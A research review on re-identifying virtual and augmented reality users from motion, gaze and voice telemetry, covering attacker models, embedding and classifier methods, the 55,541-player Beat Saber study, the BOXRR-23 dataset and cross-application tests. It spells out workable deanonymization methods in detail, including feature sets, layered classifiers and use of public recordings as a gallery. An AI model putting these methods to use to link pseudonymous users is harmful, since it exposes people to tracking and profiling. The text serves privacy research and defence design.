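# Re-identifying users of virtual and augmented reality from gaze, body motion and voice

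## What headsets record and how a recording is matched to a person

Extended reality (XR) covers virtual, augmented and mixed reality, which replace a person's view of the world with a computer-generated one or lay virtual objects over it. XR headsets track the wearer's head, hands and often eyes many times a second, and they usually have a microphone. They send a stream of positions, rotations and gaze directions, known as telemetry, to the programs the wearer runs, and those programs often send it on to other people. Re-identification means matching a recording that carries no name to the person who produced it, or to another recording of that person.

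People in shared virtual worlds meet as avatars, and a user who no longer wants to be recognized can change avatar and username in about a minute. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of 134 papers on motion data in XR, that such a user may still be identifiable, because the new avatar moves the same way as the old one.

An attacker can harm a user without learning their legal name. *Anonymization Techniques for Behavioral Biometric Data* (Hanisch, Arias-Cabarcos and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who visits several connected virtual worlds under different pseudonyms, some for professional training and others for games or adult content. The operators and other visitors could link the pseudonyms from head, hand and eye movements alone. Ibragimov and colleagues add that if the password of one account leaks, an attacker could use motion to find the same person's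 other accounts and try the password there.

### What each sensor yields

A headset has to redraw the scene whenever the wearer's head moves, so it measures the head's position along three axes and its rotation about the same three. It also tracks the hands, through controllers or cameras, because the wearer uses them to grab, point and gesture. In *Versatile User Identification in Extended Reality using Pretrained Similarity-Learning*, Rack, Kobs and colleagues (2023) used recordings of people playing the action game Half-Life: Alyx. Each frame held three position coordinates and four rotation numbers for the headset and for each of two controllers, 21 values in all. At 90 frames a second, an average session of 46 minutes produced about five million numbers. Munilla Garrido, Nair and Song (2023), who reviewed 74 publications on privacy in virtual reality, note that such data reveal the wearer's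 height and arm length.

Sensors facing the eyes estimate where each eye points. Programs use this to give avatars lifelike eyes and for foveated rendering, which draws full detail only where the wearer is looking to reduce the load on the graphics processor and save battery. Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024), in *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, used gaze recordings of 9,202 people at 72 samples a second. Gaze data of this kind consist of directions and contain no image of the iris, unlike the iris scans that unlock some headsets. Wearers have little control over their gaze data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Extended Reality Technology & Data Flows* points out that some eye data come from unconscious behaviour.

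Full-body tracking needs more equipment, such as a tracking suit or external cameras. It records the positions and rotations of joints across the body, frame by frame. Programs use this data, called a skeleton, to make an avatar walk, crouch and lean as the user does. Some headsets also track the face. Researchers have mostly studied attacks that use the signals ordinary headsets expose. Of the 62 attack papers that Ibragimov and colleagues counted, 40 used head movement, 28 used hand movement, 28 used eye movement, three used the full body and one used the face.

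Headsets have microphones so that people can talk to each other. Unlike the other signals, voice carries words, which may themselves be private. It also reveals something about the speaker's body. Hanisch and colleagues explain that the length of the vocal tract shapes the resonances of the sound. The review by Ibragimov and colleagues covers only movement, and most research on voice has been done outside XR.

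### Who can obtain the data, and where a protection can act

None of the attackers in this literature has to break into a system. Ibragimov and colleagues classify them by their position in the ordinary flow of data. They classify protection mechanisms, which change a signal to hide identity while keeping the signal usable, by where they act in that flow.

The company behind the headset or its operating system receives the sensor data before any software can alter them, and it may decide whether a protection mechanism runs. A user who distrusts this company has to act before the sensors record anything, for example by wearing shoes that change the gait, obscuring the eye-tracking sensors or deliberately moving differently. The review's term for this is physical privacy. It also protects against everyone who receives the data later, because nobody has a record of the original movement, but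 it causes discomfort, fatigue and poorer tracking. The main check on the company is that everyone knows who it is, so misuse can bring legal and reputational trouble.

Real-time attackers get the data while a session is running. A program's developer receives telemetry through the platform's programming interface, and another user can film an avatar and estimate its joint positions from the video. Such copying is hard to trace, but the data are often of lower quality, because the program may receive only some channels and the filmed avatar may be half hidden or in view for only a few seconds. The headset can defend against these attackers by altering the live stream before it reaches programs or drives the avatar, which the review calls stream privacy. The user then has to trust the headset, and the alteration has to be fast enough not to spoil the experience.

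Post-hoc attackers work from stored recordings, which they may find in research datasets, application logs or game leaderboards. Some players upload recordings of their own movements, and one dataset collects those of about 105,000 users. Whoever releases such a collection can alter it first to protect the users, which is called aggregate privacy. This doesn't have to happen in real time, so they can use slow computations and methods with formal guarantees. It doesn't protect users from anyone who received the original stream live.

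Munilla Garrido and colleagues use a slightly different classification, which treats the operator of the server that relays telemetry between users as a separate party. A headset that alters the telemetry before sending it hides the user from this operator as well as from other users. If the server alters it instead, the user is hidden from other users, but the operator still receives the original data.

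### From a recording to a match

Hanisch and colleagues describe a general four-step process: record the behaviour, compute features from it, reduce the features to a manageable number, and draw the inference. A feature can be as simple as the average height of the head. Recent systems usually leave the choice of features to a neural network. The network turns a stretch of recording into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that recordings of the same person lie close together and those of different people lie far apart.

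Rack and colleagues first reduced their recordings from 90 to 15 frames a second. They then rotated every frame so that the wearer faced forward and measured the controllers' positions relative to the head. As a result, a wave of the hand produces the same numbers anywhere in the room. They also replaced positions with accelerations, which removes the wearer's standing height from the direct input. Their network read 500 frames at a time, about 33 seconds, and produced one embedding for each stretch.

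The network is trained on recordings from many people to produce similar embeddings for the same person and dissimilar ones for different people. This way of comparing movements also works for people who weren't in the training data. Rack and colleagues used 27 players for training and nine for tuning, then tested on 27 others. Adding a new person took seconds because it only required computing and storing some embeddings. A network trained to choose from a fixed list of names would need retraining, which can take hours or days, so the embedding method saves considerable time for an attacker with a growing list of targets.

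The stored embeddings with known owners form the gallery. The recording whose owner the attacker wants to find is the probe. To compare them, many systems use cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of the arrow from the origin to the point a. Real embeddings have many entries (128 in the gaze study by Lohr and colleagues), but this example uses two. Suppose the probe is (3, 4), Ana's gallery entry is (4, 3) and Ben's is (5, 0). The probe's similarity to Ana is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and to Ben is (15 + 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.60, so Ana is the better match.

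Longer recordings allow more than one comparison. Lohr and colleagues cut gaze data into five-second pieces and averaged the embeddings. For each stretch of a recording, Rack and colleagues found the 50 nearest gallery embeddings and picked the person who appeared most often among them. They then identified the user as the person picked for the most stretches.

### Identification, verification and login

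In identification, an attacker compares an unnamed recording with the whole gallery of named recordings to find out whose it is. Verification is the narrower task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. It needs only one comparison, and the system accepts the pair if their similarity reaches a threshold.

The Rank-1 rate measures identification. It is the share of probes whose closest match in the gallery comes from the same person. If ten people each have one gallery recording and one probe, and eight of the probes are most similar to the same person's gallery recording, the Rank-1 rate is 80%. Guessing would give 10% on average.

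For verification, the same ten people supply ten same-person pairs and 90 different-person pairs. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

| Threshold | Same-person pairs rejected | Different-person pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| 0.70 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| 0.80 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 90 (0%) |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two percentages are equal, here 10%. An EER of 50% means the test is no better than a coin toss. A lower EER means more accurate recognition and less anonymity, so a protection mechanism should raise it.

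Much of the evidence on re-identification comes from research on login systems. Lohr and colleagues studied gaze as a way to unlock a headset. Rack and colleagues imagine a social world in which two avatars both claim to be "Marc" and the system picks out the impostor. An attacker would run the same computation, and whoever holds the recordings that users supply at enrolment could use them as a gallery to match new recordings against. However, a login system can ask the user to follow a jumping dot for 20 seconds, while an attacker has to use whatever movements the user happens to make, so accuracy at login may overstate how well an attack would work. Protecting privacy can also conflict with login, because a mechanism that hid identity from every program would stop those programs from recognising users by movement when the users want it.

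### Why the size of the candidate pool matters

The candidate pool is the group of people from whom the attacker must pick, and chance accuracy is one divided by the size of that group. An accuracy percentage therefore means very little without the pool size, as Ibragimov and colleagues illustrate. With two candidates, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. Among 55,000 candidates, roughly the pool in a study of 55,541 players of the game Beat Saber, guessing would succeed about 0.0018% of the time, so 50% accuracy is about 27,500 times better than chance.

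Identification also gets harder as the pool grows, because the right person has to outscore every other candidate and a larger pool is more likely to contain someone similar. Suppose a probe resembles its owner's gallery recording so well that only one stranger in 1,000 would score higher. If strangers' scores are independent, the probability that the owner ranks first is 0.999 raised to the number of strangers, which is about 91% in a pool of 100, 37% in a pool of 1,000 and practically zero in a pool of 10,000. The same pattern appears in face recognition, where the studies summarised in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) found that larger galleries raise the scores of the wrong candidates and leave the scores of true matches largely unchanged.

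*Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (Friedman, Djanian and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of adding people, using synthetic people described by ten features each. The Rank-1 rate fell from about 58% among 1,000 people to under 15% among 64,000, or roughly seven percentage points for each doubling. The EER did not change, because adding people adds more pairs of the same kind and the proportion of errors stays the same. More features per person could offset the fall in the Rank-1 rate, which is one reason an attacker would want several signals at once.

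Lohr and colleagues then found the same split in real gaze data. In random groups of 250 to 5,000 people, the EER stayed between 0.41% and 0.45%, while the Rank-1 rate fell as the groups grew. They fitted a curve to that decline and estimated that identification would do no better than chance at around 148,000 people. They concluded that gaze alone cannot re-identify people in a sufficiently large pool. The estimate warrants caution because it extrapolates to a group almost thirty times the size of the largest one tested, and any falling curve of the kind they fitted eventually reaches zero. An attacker can also often shrink the pool using other information, such as language, time zone or a list of who attended an event.

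Most published Rank-1 rates also assume a closed set, in which every probe belongs to somebody in the gallery. The textbook chapter *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* treats the open set as the general case, in which the system must first decide whether the person is in the gallery. Real attackers will often face an open set, and they need a threshold to avoid naming people who aren't in the gallery. Even a threshold that accepts only one stranger in 50,000, the level at which Lohr and colleagues tested gaze for login, produces about one false match on average in a search through 55,000 strangers. A system that works very well for login on a single headset can therefore still be unreliable for identifying one person among many.

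### Attackers who know about the protection

A protection mechanism may look strong only because it was tested against an oblivious attacker, who does not know that the data were altered, rather than an adaptive one, who knows and adjusts the attack.

Suppose a mechanism mirrors every recording, so that left becomes right. An oblivious attacker compares the mirrored probes with an ordinary gallery, and many matches fail. An adaptive attacker mirrors the gallery too and regains the original accuracy, because mirroring removes no information about identity. Real mechanisms are subtler, but attackers can adapt to them too. According to Ibragimov and colleagues, an adaptive attacker may train on altered data, try to remove the noise, or use an unprotected signal instead, such as head movement when only gaze is protected. In the studies they cite, adaptive attackers consistently did better than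 oblivious ones.

Researchers simulate the oblivious attacker by altering only the test recordings, and the adaptive attacker by altering the training recordings as well. The adaptive test takes more work, and about half of the defence papers in the review ran only the oblivious one. Hanisch and colleagues, who studied voice, gait, gaze and other behaviour, likewise found that researchers often measured the drop in accuracy without retraining the recogniser. They also found that many mechanisms have so few possible settings that an attacker who knows the method could try them all. Some designers account for an attacker from the start by using adversarial training, which trains a model that hides identity against another that tries to recover it.

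### Differential privacy

Testing can only cover the attacks that somebody thought of. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit that holds whatever the attacker knows about the mechanism. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. The mechanism M has to be random, usually because it adds noise. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

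Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Including or leaving out one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times more likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 at ε = 1. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, so the guarantee still holds but provides almost no protection.

When a headset alters a single user's live stream, it can't hide that user's data among other people's. In this setting, D and D′ stand for any two recordings that could have gone into the mechanism, and ε limits how confidently an attacker can re-identify the user. An attacker who starts out undecided between two candidates can end up at most 52.5% sure of the right one at ε = 0.1, and at most 73% sure at ε = 1. At ε = 10, the limit is above 99.99%.

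A differential privacy guarantee for a person's whole recording is far stronger than one for a single frame, though a paper may report the same ε for both. The guarantee also weakens with each release, because the values of ε add up. A mechanism that used an ε of only 0.01 for each frame, at 90 frames a second, would reach a total of 54 within a minute. Hanisch and colleagues found that none of the differentially private techniques they reviewed could run continuously without eventually exhausting the privacy budget, the limit on total ε, even though most of the intended uses were continuous. They suggest variants designed for unending streams, such as w-event privacy, which limits the privacy loss within any stretch of a chosen length but not over the whole recording.

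## Head and hand motion: 55,541 Beat Saber players

Before 2023, most studies of identification from head and hand motion recruited no more than 60 people. The largest exception, *Personal identifiability of user tracking data during observation of 360-degree VR video* (Miller, Herrera and colleagues, 2020), recorded 511 people, most of them visitors to a technology museum. In a headset, each person watched five 20-second 360-degree videos and answered questions after each one. These tasks were not designed to identify people, and the participants mostly stood still.

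The researchers cut the tracking data into one-second clips. Each clip contained 18 streams of numbers: three positions and three rotation angles for the head and for each hand. They summarised every stream by its minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation, which gave 90 features per clip. They then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the headset was above a certain height. For each video or questionnaire held back from training, the prediction was the name with the most votes across its clips. The predictions were correct 95.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance.

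When Miller and colleagues shuffled the values for headset height between clips, accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, more than for any other feature. The next most useful features were how far forward the person stood and the angles at which they held the controllers at rest. The researchers described all of these as static features rather than habits of movement. Accuracy was 19.5% using only head rotation, which does not measure height.

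Nair, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) objected in *Truth in Motion* that height and arm span may have been enough to tell apart the 511 people in Miller and colleagues' study. They added that the experiment had not shown that a person could be recognised from one use of a headset to the next. Miller and colleagues had collected all of a person's data in one sitting of at most 30 minutes, and nobody took the headset off. Some of the features could therefore have identified the sitting rather than the person, for example through the fit of the headset or the spot where the person stood. Removing all horizontal positions lowered the accuracy only to 92.5%, so the spot on the floor explains little of the result. The fit of the headset may still explain some of it.

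### Recordings from a public leaderboard

A much larger pool and recordings from different days could address both points. Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, used data of this kind from Beat Saber, a game in which players hold a virtual sword in each hand and slice blocks that fly towards them in time with music. Each block's colour shows which sword to use, and an arrow usually shows the direction of the cut. Players also duck under walls and keep their swords away from bombs. A level, which players call a map, consists of a song and its obstacles.

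Some players install BeatLeader, an extension that ranks their scores against other players'. With each score it uploads a recording of the player's head and hand movements, so others can check that the score is genuine. Anyone can view these recordings online. The researchers obtained 2,669,886 of them, from 55,541 players in more than 40 countries using more than 20 types of device. The median recording lasted just under three minutes. The median player had uploaded 14 recordings, and the number per player ranged from one to 4,509.

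The researchers grouped each player's recordings into sessions, placing two recordings in the same session if no more than ten minutes separated them. They then assigned each whole session to either training or testing, so that no session contributed to both. In almost all cases the training and test recordings came from different days, so learning where a player stood on one day would have helped the classifier little.

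The division is less clear for players with few recordings. The researchers describe splitting each player's data into at least four sessions, but a player who uploaded a single recording can't supply four, and they don't explain how they handled such players. About 27% of the players had five recordings or fewer. These players were considerably harder to identify than the rest, so any overlap between their training and test data probably did little to raise the overall result.

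The classifier could not have identified players simply by recognising their favourite songs. BeatLeader's leaderboards hold only a player's best score on each map, so the same player and map never appeared in both training and testing. Each clip also covered a single block, which is too little to reveal the song. However, players who prefer very fast maps will swing faster in all their sessions, and the classifier could use that preference even on songs absent from its training data.

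### Features measured around each block

Nair and colleagues built each clip around the moment when a sword cut a block. They summarised the second before the cut and the second after it separately, using the same five statistics as Miller and colleagues. Their one change was to describe rotation with a quaternion, which has four numbers, instead of three angles. An angle can jump from 359 degrees to zero during a tiny turn, which distorts averages, and quaternions mostly avoid this problem. Each of the three tracked objects has three position numbers and four rotation numbers. Taking five statistics of each number gives 105 features for each second, or 210 for the clip.

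Another 22 features described the block and the cut, including the block's position, colour and required direction, the speed and angle of the sword, how far the cut passed from the block's centre, and how early or late it came. These features let the classifier compare how different people cut the same kind of block. Those differences help reveal who a player is, whereas one person's downward and sideways cuts differ because the game asked for different movements.

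Before building the full system, the researchers tried several sets of features on 500 randomly chosen players. They trained on 150 clips from each player and tested on 15:

| Features | Number | Correct from one clip | Correct from 15 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, rotation as three angles | 90 | 69.3% | 93.4% |
| Motion, rotation as a quaternion | 105 | 80.1% | 96.6% |
| Block and cut only | 22 | 14.8% | 43.8% |
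| Motion in one second around the cut, plus block and cut | 127 | 83.8% | 98.2% |
| Motion before and after the cut, plus block and cut | 232 | 93.2% | 100% |

Separating the swing towards the block from the follow-through produced the biggest gain in the lower half of the table. An attacker who could see a player's movements but not the blocks would lose some accuracy, though motion alone identified 96.6% of players in a pool of this size. The researchers later obtained the data from the 360-degree video study and report that their techniques raised identification accuracy on that data from 95.0% to 99.8%.

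### Dividing the players among 25 models

The classifier was LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. On the same 500 players, it identified the player from 93.2% of single clips, compared with 32.1% for a random forest and at most 84% for the neural networks the researchers tried.

The time and memory LightGBM needs grow with the square of the number of people to identify, so ten times as many people require about a hundred times as much of each. The researchers estimated that training one model for all the players would take more than seven days and nearly four terabytes of memory, so they trained 25 smaller models in three layers instead.

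The first layer consists of ten models, each trained on a different group of about 5,500 players. Each model can only predict a player from its own group, so when a new clip is given to all ten, at least nine of the predictions are wrong. But a model usually assigns a lower probability to its top prediction when the right player isn't in its group. Choosing the prediction with the highest probability is correct about 90% of the time when the test uses 50 clips per player.

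The second layer divides the same players into ten different groups. A wrong player who happened to score highly in one group is compared with other people in the second layer, while the right player tends to score highly in both. Combining the two layers raised the accuracy only slightly, to 91.0%.

The third layer helps distinguish between players who move alike. The researchers ran the first two layers on a separate set of sessions and noted every mistake. They linked each misidentified player to up to five players the system had found similar, and players connected by a chain of links formed a group. This produced five groups, and the researchers trained one more model on each. If the first two layers identify someone in one of these groups, that group's model makes the final identification. This brought accuracy to 94.3%.

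The results also suggest that accuracy with this signal falls slowly as the candidate pool grows. A first-layer model was right 93.1% of the time when tested only on its own group of about 5,500 players. With all ten groups included, accuracy was 90.2%. The tenfold increase in the pool therefore lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, whereas the Rank-1 rate in Friedman and colleagues' simulation, with only ten features per person, fell by about seven points with every doubling.

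### Results, and why pooling clips helps

Training used 150 two-second clips from each player, or five minutes of motion. The researchers then measured how often the system named the right player as they gave it more clips from the test sessions. Nair and colleagues reported the 20-second figure in their conference slides and the others in the paper:

| Motion used | Clips | Correct | Compared with chance |
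|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1 | 48.45% | 26,900 times better |
| 10 seconds | 5 | 73.20% | 40,700 times better |
| 20 seconds | 10 | 82.9% | 46,000 times better |
| 60 seconds | 30 | 92.78% | 51,500 times better |
| 100 seconds | 50 | 94.33% | 52,400 times better |

A random guess would identify the right player in this pool about 0.0018% of the time. Miller and colleagues' 95.3% accuracy is almost the same as the accuracy in the bottom row, but it is only about 490 times better than chance because their pool had 511 people. The right Beat Saber player was among the system's top three candidates 97.25% of the time, which may be enough for an attacker who can check a few names by other means.

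To pool clips, a system can add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each person, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose there are three candidates and three clips:

| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.024 |
| Cem | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.010 |

The second clip alone points to Cem. Ana is still clearly the best match overall, because she matches fairly well in every clip and Cem matches well in only one. An odd swing can briefly make a player look like someone else, but the next odd swing will usually make them look like yet another person. Because these wrong matches are spread over thousands of players, the right player is the one who matches repeatedly.

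A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each clip is right 48.45% of the time, independently of the others, and that no two wrong clips ever point to the same person. The right name then wins a simple vote whenever it comes up at least twice. With five clips the probability of this is

1 − 0.5155⁵ − 5 × 0.4845 × 0.5155⁴ ≈ 0.79

The measured figure was 73%, so scattered errors would account for most of the gain from one clip to five. But with 50 clips, the same calculation predicts practically no errors, and the system still got more than one player in 20 wrong. Those remaining errors must recur from clip to clip. Some players probably move almost exactly like someone else in the pool, or played differently in the test session. Others may have two accounts, in which case the test could count an error even when the system found the right person. More motion from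 the same session does little to correct these errors, which explains why the curve flattens after the first minute.

Nair and colleagues concluded that motion can identify people about as well as a face or a fingerprint. However, in *Truth in Motion* they took their figures for other biometrics from a 2003 US government evaluation. High-end fingerprint sensors in that evaluation reached 90% accuracy among 10,000 people, while the best face recognition systems reached it among only 500. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that these technologies have improved greatly since.

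### Body measurements and movement habits

Nair and colleagues used information gain, which a decision-tree model records for each feature, to find out what had identified their players. Information gain is the reduction in uncertainty about who the player is each time the tree splits the data on a given feature.

The two most important features were the greatest height of the headset before and after the cut, which largely reflect the player's height and posture. The next six appeared to measure the length of the player's outstretched arms. The researchers estimate that these eight features together supply about 12 bits of information. Each bit halves the pool of candidates, so 12 bits can distinguish about 4,000 (2¹²) people.

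Identifying one person among the 511 in the earlier study takes about nine bits of information. By this estimate, body measurements alone could have identified them, so the objection to that study was sound. Identifying one of the 55,541 players takes almost 16 bits. If the classifier had only height and arm length, each combination of measurements would fit about 14 players on average, and the system could not have reached 94% accuracy.

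Movement features made up 73.9% of the information gain over all 232 features, static measurements 22.9%, and features of the block and the cut 3.2%. The top-ranked individual features were static, however. The researchers explain that height is useful in every clip because it hardly changes, while any one movement feature helps only with certain kinds of cut. Movement contributes more in total because there are many more movement features.

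These percentages describe what the model used, but they can't show how well it would have done without the rest. The paper doesn't report the direct test, which would be to remove every trace of height and arm length and run the identification again. It also doesn't show how the researchers arrived at 12 bits. The two categories overlap too, because the path of a hand through a swing depends on both arm length and habit.

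The differences between players are better evidence that habit matters. The system was more than 99.5% accurate on the roughly 5,000 players who had uploaded at least 100 recordings, and much less accurate on those who had uploaded five or fewer. It was trained on 150 clips from each player, so the frequent players did not have more training data. Nair and colleagues suggest that practice gives people a more distinctive and repeatable style. Height can't explain the difference, because practice doesn't make a person's height easier to recognise. But part of the difference may arise because a frequent player's 150 clips could come from many sessions, so the classifier would be trained on more of that person's day-to-day variation.

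Equipment could also have contributed. The researchers excluded the headset's make from the features, but players with a Valve Index, which tracks movement very precisely, were easier to identify than average, and players with Windows Mixed Reality headsets were harder. Tracking quality evidently affects the recorded motion. If a device also leaves its own pattern in the data, a player who never changes headset would be a little easier to identify for a reason unrelated to their body.

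The evidence makes it very unlikely that height and arm length alone identified the Beat Saber players. It is much less certain how much the players' habits contributed.

### How far the result reaches

Beat Saber suits this kind of identification unusually well. Players make the same few cutting movements thousands of times, and the recordings include exactly which block each movement was responding to. In a social world people wave, point, walk about or do nothing, and an attacker may have no comparable event to use for aligning the clips. Nair and colleagues call this their most important limitation. They tested one game, and several of their features exist only in that game, so separate tests are needed to find out whether anyone could follow a player into another program or recognise the same person much later.

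The players are not typical headset owners either. All of them had chosen to modify the game and publish their scores, and the leaderboard kept only each player's best performance on a map, which is likely to be practised and consistent. A typical newcomer, or someone having an off day, would probably be harder to identify, as the results for players with few recordings suggest.

The headline accuracy also comes from a closed set, but the researchers ran a smaller open-set test with 5,554 players from the training data and as many new ones. The first two layers of the classifier tend to agree more, and to give higher probabilities, for known players than for new ones. The researchers trained a simple model to use these differences to tell the two groups apart, and tested it on 555 players from each. It correctly classified 93.3% of the known players and 91.9% of the new ones.

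That is good performance when half of the recordings come from people in the gallery, but an attacker might face very different proportions. If only ten of 1,000 recordings came from people in the gallery, then at these error rates the system would accept about nine of the ten, along with about 80 of the 990 strangers. Roughly nine out of ten matches would be wrong. The result is most worrying when the attacker already has reason to think the target is in the gallery, as when a company compares two sets of its own customers.

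### BOXRR-23

The study's dataset kept growing, and the researchers released it in 2023 as the Berkeley Open Extended Reality Recordings (BOXRR-23). It contains 4.7 million recordings from 105,852 people. Most come from Beat Saber and the rest from Tilt Brush, a program for drawing in three dimensions. The doctoral dissertation *The Unprecedented Risks and Opportunities of Extended Reality Motion Data* describes it as more than 200 times larger than any earlier research collection of motion recordings.

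The identification study is unusually easy to check because *USENIX'23 Artifact Appendix* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides the code, the computed features and instructions for repeating each main result. The full computation takes about 12 days on one powerful desktop computer, but a version with fewer players takes about an hour.

The researchers removed the players' identities before publishing the recordings and ask anyone who uses the data not to try to restore them, a request their own results show is necessary. Miller and colleagues had already warned that removing names from tracking data accomplishes very little in practice, and many of the original recordings are still on a public leaderboard. Copies of the data have also spread. *boxrr-23*, on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, stores about five terabytes with a separate archive for each person, which makes it as convenient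 for building a gallery as for research.

Having so many recordings per person made stronger attacks possible. In the original study, neural networks had done worse than decision trees. In *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) then designed a network that processes 30 seconds of motion at a time. Like the older systems, it first summarises each second, but it learns which summaries to compute and how to combine them. Trained on players with a great deal of data, it identified more than 90% of 500 people across sessions, even when existing protection mechanisms had altered the recordings. This result led the group to develop a stronger protection.

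The same research group surveyed 1,006 of these players and found that models could infer more than 40 personal attributes from their motion recordings, including age, country, substance use and some disabilities. An attacker who can't identify the person in a recording may therefore still learn a good deal about that person, and can use those attributes to narrow the pool of candidates.

Other researchers have since used the collection. *Effect of Data Degradation on Motion Re-Identification* (2024) examined how reducing the quality of motion data affects identification, using the 500 people with the most recordings. It trained the attack on each person's earliest 400 recordings and tested it on their latest 50. Outside privacy research, *Robo-Saber* (2026) used about 2.36 million recordings from 71,070 real players to train a system that generates the head and hand movements of simulated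 Beat Saber players.

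## The same people in another program or on another day

Nair and colleagues identified 94% of 55,541 players, but all their recordings came from Beat Saber. An attacker who takes a player's name from the leaderboard and looks for that player in a social world has to match recordings from two programs, usually made on different days and sometimes with different headsets.

### What a model can learn besides the person

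A model trained to identify people will use any pattern that correlates with identity in its training data. Suppose Ana always plays a shooting game on one make of headset and Ben always plays a rhythm game on another. A model could tell their recordings apart perfectly by how far their hands travel, or by small quirks in the headsets' tracking, without learning anything about either person, so it would fail if they swapped games and headsets.

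Rack and colleagues sort these misleading patterns by source. The task determines much of the movement, since anyone who throws a ball makes a throwing motion. Other patterns come from the headset's hardware, software and calibration, and from where the wearer stood and which way they faced during the session. People also change from day to day. *Who Is Alyx?*, the collection of Half-Life: Alyx recordings that Rack and colleagues used, has two sessions per player, on different days and in different chapters of the game. *Deep Learning for Virtual Reality User Identification* (2026), which compares neural networks on that collection, lists practice, fatigue and surroundings among the reasons a player's movement varies between sessions.

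To measure how much accuracy depends on one of these influences, an experiment has to change only that influence between the gallery and the probe, then compare the accuracy with that of a test in which nothing changed.

| Effect to measure | Change between gallery and probe | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | Headset and day |
| Headset | Headset | Program and day |
| Day | Day | Program and headset |

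Everyone in the experiment also has to use the same programs on the same kinds of headset, or the model can rely on differences like those between Ana and Ben. Few studies meet all of these conditions. *Kinetic Signatures* comes fairly close, with 24 people who did several virtual sports and exercises in two sessions a week apart.

A method can also work in many programs without being able to match people between them. Rack and colleagues trained a model on Half-Life: Alyx players, then tested it on another group's recordings of 41 other people throwing a virtual ball in two sessions with three headsets. From three-second throws, the model identified people far more often than chance. But the gallery and the probes both consisted of throws, and both came either from one headset or from the same mix of all three. The test therefore showed that an attacker could reuse a trained model in a new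 program, but not that anyone could match a ball-thrower to a Half-Life player. The model also did especially well on recordings from the HTC Vive, which is closely related to the headset in its training data. This suggests that it had learned something about the device.

### Five programs on one headset

Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025), in *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, tested matching between programs directly. At the University of Würzburg they recorded 49 people, 38 of whom had never played a virtual reality game. Everyone used the same five programs in the same order, for 10 to 15 minutes each:

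- Synth Riders, a rhythm game in which players move their hands along a path in time with music
- Superhot VR, a shooting game in which time advances only when the player moves
- Beat Saber
- Half-Life: Alyx
- a conversation with an experimenter in a social virtual world, mostly about the games

This produced more than 60 hours of motion data. The programs required very different movement. In an average minute, the left controller travelled about 42 metres in Beat Saber and seven in the conversation.

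The researchers converted the recordings into velocities relative to the head and trained two models. Each model combined two kinds of neural network that process sequences, a transformer and a recurrent network.

The first model was a classifier, which picks a name from a fixed list. For each person and program, the researchers used 45% of the data for training, 20% for tuning and 35% for testing. The classifier picked the right person out of 49 for 43.2% of the 20-second test clips. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. It did best in Beat Saber, at 68.7%, and worst in Half-Life: Alyx, at 27.8%. Taking a vote over two and a half minutes of clips raised the average only to 46.2%.

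Schach and colleagues take this low score, 43.2%, as further evidence that models struggle across programs, because one classifier had to cover all five. The score shows that their classifier was weak, but it is little evidence about matching between programs, because the classifier only had to recognise people in programs it had already seen them use. Testing recognition in a new program would have required a separate classifier for each program, and the researchers didn't train any.

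The second model used similarity learning, the embedding method that Rack and colleagues had used. The researchers trained it on 23 people, tuned it on nine and tested it on the other 17. They could therefore fill the gallery with recordings from one program and take the probes from another:

| Test among 17 people | Chance | Same program | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest match for a 15-second clip | 5.9% | 83.1% (72.3–88.0%) | 18.0% (10.5–22.6%) |
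| Most frequent match over 10 minutes | 5.9% | 100% | 30.8% (9.0–57.7%) |
| Right person in the top three over 10 minutes | 17.6% | 100% | 56.0% (29.1–76.4%) |

The ranges cover individual programs or pairs of programs. After ten minutes, accuracy passed 50% between Superhot VR and Half-Life: Alyx. The researchers think this is because both games let players move freely, so people make more of the same movements in both.

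XR Hub Würzburg's *Motion-Based User Identification* (2026), a summary from the same university, reports an average accuracy of 78.5% "across all users and applications". This is not a cross-program rate, because the gallery in that test held recordings from all five programs, and every probe could match a recording of the same person in the same program.

The people, the headset model and the laboratory stayed the same throughout, and each person used the programs one after another. The change of program therefore explains most of the fall from 83.1% to 18.0%. Within each program, the gallery and the probe came from a single stretch of play, which probably inflates the within-program figures but doesn't affect the cross-program ones. A ten-minute probe leaves at most five minutes of that stretch for the gallery, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers separated the two.

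A real attacker would often also have to match recordings from different days and headsets, which would be harder. But 23 people is a very small training set, and better models may well exceed 18%. Rack and colleagues found that their own similarity model kept improving as they added people, up to the 27 they had.

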